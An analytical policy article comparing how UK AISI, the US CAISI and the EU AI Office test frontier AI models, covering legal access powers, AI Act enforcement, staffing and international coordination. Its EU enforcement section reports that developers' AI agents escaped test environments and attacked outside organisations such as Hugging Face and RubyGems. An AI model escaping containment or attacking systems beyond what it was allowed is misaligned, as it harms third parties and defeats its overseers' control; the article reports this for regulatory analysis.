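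He told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Greater awareness may explain part of the increase, since victims cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI, and an attack on Britain's welfare ministry had put the subject in the news.

The letter named an American company's newest model and described its weaknesses within three weeks of the model's release. CAISI had published nothing comparable on an American model in 2026. But Burnham chose to make the letter public, and it supported a policy he was launching that day. Publishing a finding that embarrassed him would be stronger evidence that the institute is free to publish what it finds.

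### Whether the law should require access

Labour has considered compulsory testing before. In November 2024 Kyle said he planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later, neither had happened. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), a PoliticsHome article from October, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

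Supporters of a legal power can cite September, when access ended without anyone in Britain having a say. A tester with a right to see the next model would also have less reason to be lenient with the current one. Voluntary access also lets the company control what others learn. At the committee hearing, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories now wanted governments to intervene. If that is true, political conditions for a legal power are better than they were in 2024.

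The objection is that a law can make developers hand over a model but can't make them help much with testing it. The institute benefits from versions with reduced safeguards, from engineers who answer questions at short notice, and from companies that mention a problem before anyone asks. A developer could meet a legal duty by providing only the finished model, a manual and four days' access. Judging by its October statement, the institute prefers cooperation. It has a reason to say so, because it must keep its partners happy, but it also knows better than anyone what they provide voluntarily.

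Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the power to a minister or regulator and leaving the institute as the tester. Officials would use the power only when a company refused a voluntary agreement. Companies would still know who had asked for the order, so some tension would remain, but the scientists would not have to threaten the engineers they work with.

Geography is the harder problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States. British law would reach Google DeepMind most easily, because it has its headquarters in London. It also already has a research agreement with the institute. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but that would not cover models used only inside a company or, like Mythos 5.1, offered only to Americans. If the US government told a company to withhold a model that Britain wanted to test,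 the company would probably obey the US government, which could shut it down, and might delay the model's release in Britain.

A statute would therefore have helped only a little in September. It would have given the companies a legal reason to resist an informal request, but not to resist a direct order. A written agreement between the two governments would address the dispute more directly. It could let American agencies test first, for a fixed number of days, and then guarantee the institute its turn before release. Trump or a successor could still abandon the agreement, but would have to do so openly.

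## The European AI Office and the international network of testing institutes

CAISI and UK AISI only test models, but the European Union's AI Office also has the legal power to regulate developers. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, order a developer to withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines.

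The Office is not independent of politicians. Any reference to the AI Office in the AI Act means the Commission, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen.

### Which models count and what developers must do

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's revoked order. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its parameter count, dataset size and number of registered users.

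The threshold is public, unlike the American one, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models with systemic risk. But the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained only on biological data might help someone make a weapon yet fall far below the 10²⁵ threshold, and it might not count as a general-purpose model.

Article 55 gives developers of these models four main duties. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test the model, including by attacking it. So the developer does the routine testing and the Office checks the work. Most large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply, but a company can comply in its own way.

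The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July and made the Office solely responsible for AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### From a question to a fine

| Article | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests from 24 August |
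| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though a spokesman raised the possibility |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The process can start with an informal "structured dialogue" before any request for documentation or information, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). If the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model.

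The European Commission can demand far more access than the published terms of the American agreements provide. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set a deadline and a minimum speed for the service. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the test. This would seem to entitle the Commission to a version with reduced safeguards, although the regulation doesn't mention one. The Commission can also have the developer switch off its logs of what the testers do, which would help keep the test questions out of the next model's training data.

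If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

The AI Office can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. A European official in Lutnick's position in June would have had to identify a rule that Anthropic appeared to have broken.

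### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that put the number of recipients at more than 30. The Office asked how developers protect their models, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor them after release. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen also sent many questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

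Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026), summarising the story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests but did not name the companies.

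A month earlier, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If an agent escapes from a simulated network and attacks a real company, the developer could argue that the whole episode belongs to an excluded test, because nobody planned a trial outside the simulation.

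The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That makes sense for a model the company later sells in Europe, but is much harder to defend for one it never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, designed around the sale of products.

One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If OpenAI was already selling the version used in the attack in Europe, an exclusion for unreleased models would be a weak defence. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU.

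The duty to report incidents has not worked well so far. The Commission admitted that OpenAI had not reported a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. OpenAI was already required to report it, because developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". Euractiv links to a story saying that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post.

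### Staff, outside experts and publication

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July Stan gave the unit's size as 36, which may reflect departures or a different way of counting. Both figures are a little above CAISI's roughly 30 and far below UK AISI's 200, and this unit also has to enforce a law against companies with large legal departments.

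The July amendments added a clause promising the Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the EU's annual budget. Critics in the EU have attacked both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The Commission can fill some of the gap by appointing outside experts to run evaluations on its behalf. It first checks whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and what contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It has to take such contracts into account but doesn't have to reject everyone who has one. A strict reading of the rule would exclude much of the field, because many of the best private evaluators work under contract to the developers. The White House Accord has no comparable test of independence for auditors.

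It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026 for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A simple majority of the panel can send the Commission an alert about a model, which can lead to an evaluation or to the model's designation as a systemic risk. A third of the members can authorise a request for information (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The experts can therefore formally raise a danger that officials would prefer to leave alone, but the Commission decides what to do. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

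The Office also opened a complaints channel and a confidential whistleblower channel. These could matter more than further testing, because a developer's employees may know about an incident months before regulators do.

The Commission mostly publishes procedural material, including its experts' names, their declarations of interest and workshop reports, such as one on its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. No published test result for a named model appears in the accounts of its first four months.

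Stronger legal powers may make it harder to publish evaluations. Companies that are legally required to hand over weights and source code want them kept secret, and the Commission must not disclose business secrets or other confidential information from its proceedings. Articles 91 to 93 don't require it to publish an evaluation. Buyers can currently learn more about how a model performed from UK AISI, which has no legal powers, than from the Commission.

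### What member states keep secret

Defence and intelligence are mainly the responsibility of the EU's member states, and the AI Act does not change this. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, and preserves each state's powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. A model that a company sells to the public remains covered even if an army also uses it. The Office can therefore test a commercial model for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the kinds of danger the systemic risk rules are meant to address. A targeting system built only for a defence ministry is outside its authority.

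The more serious problem is that the Office may lack the intelligence it needs to choose the right tests. Suppose a French intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group has failed three times to stabilise a particular toxin. The best test of a new model would be whether it could solve that step. But the Act doesn't oblige France to tell the Office, so the Office's testers might spend a month on a step the group had already mastered and conclude that the model adds little. They would have made no statistical error, and nobody outside the agency could tell them they had tested the wrong step.

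The same goes for software flaws that a member state's agency is keeping secret, perhaps to use them itself. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps the Office, and member states must "facilitate" its tasks, but neither arrangement gives the Office a right to intelligence files. In this respect, the Office is closer to a private evaluator than to CAISI, which can draw on the NSA and the weapons laboratories through TRAINS, or to UK AISI, which has links to GCHQ.

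Member states could fix much of this by sending security-cleared staff to help write the tests, without handing over any files. A state with a strong intelligence service might hesitate, because the results would go to a body that serves all 27 members.

### Whether the law has brought better access

The European AI Office is not known to have used its right to demand access to a model in the four months since that right took effect, so it is too early to tell whether a company would comply promptly, provide only the minimum or go to court.

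The early evidence is mixed. The Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily inadequate, so the law has at least let it ask again with the possibility of a fine. But Anthropic had voluntarily offered ENISA access to Mythos before the powers began. UK AISI, which relies entirely on voluntary cooperation, tested early versions of Mythos 5 and has published far more than the Office about what such models can do. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the Office's first requests for training-data summaries "a necessary first step" but said that information requests alone could not enforce the Act.

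UK AISI could lose its advantage quickly, as it did in September at the White House's request. A company would find it harder to set aside a formal European decision at Washington's request, because it could be fined for refusing access, but it would still have to choose which government to refuse.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. If the powers don't cover those models, the Office would have a legal right to see only released models and would depend on cooperation to see the unreleased ones that CAISI and UK AISI see under their agreements. A model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, might never fall under the Act.

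### An international network under a new name

The AI Office also represents the EU in the international network of testing institutes, which dates from 2024. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by July 2026 its name was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

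The British and American units had both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, so the network's old name no longer described two of its most important members. The new name is also more accurate because the AI Office was never an institute. Ten governments can agree on how to measure a model even if they disagree about regulation. But the name no longer includes the purpose of the measurements, and some members want more than better methods. The EU supports a proposal from Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

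The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed the network's first guidance on good evaluation practice. AISI reports that they also discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents.

Joint tests show why common methods are needed. CAISI's own score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench was 21.4%, and its joint score with UK AISI was 24%. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for its own score. If the joint score had the same standard error, that of the difference would be √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points, and the gap of 2.6 points would be about twice that. Chance could explain a gap of that size, though only just, and so could a change in the agent software or the token budget. These two members have worked together for a long time, and ten institutes with different software and languages would probably disagree more.

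### When one member's results become secret

Nobody could have noticed that gap if either score had been classified. Cross-border testing depends on members comparing results for the same model and finding out why they differ. If one member can share only its conclusion, the others have to trust it or repeat the work, and the smaller institutes don't have the resources to repeat much.

The institutes can repeat the testing most easily on open-weight models, and closed American models are harder. Under Executive Order 14409, the closed models' classified scores come from a secret benchmark, so another institute with the same model might still not know which tasks the NSA used or how close the model came to the threshold. A hospital in Lyon or Nairobi may use software with the same flaws as one in Ohio, but its government would have to wait for the US government to share a warning.

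Classification could also divide the network. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have established ways of exchanging secrets. The other six members, which are outside the alliance, could end up contributing to common methods while the most important results circulate only among those four. Even alliance membership guarantees little, as Britain found in September.

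Members can still share methods, harmless practice tasks and warnings stripped of technical detail. But a method developed without results from the hardest tests is likely to be weakest on the most capable models. The United States was still a member in July, after the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Unlike most of the others, the AI Office has a way around this. If an American company sells a closed model in Europe, the Commission can demand access and run its own tests, regardless of what the NSA has classified. It could then tell its partners how it ran the tests, but the Act's confidentiality rules might prevent it from sharing some of the results.
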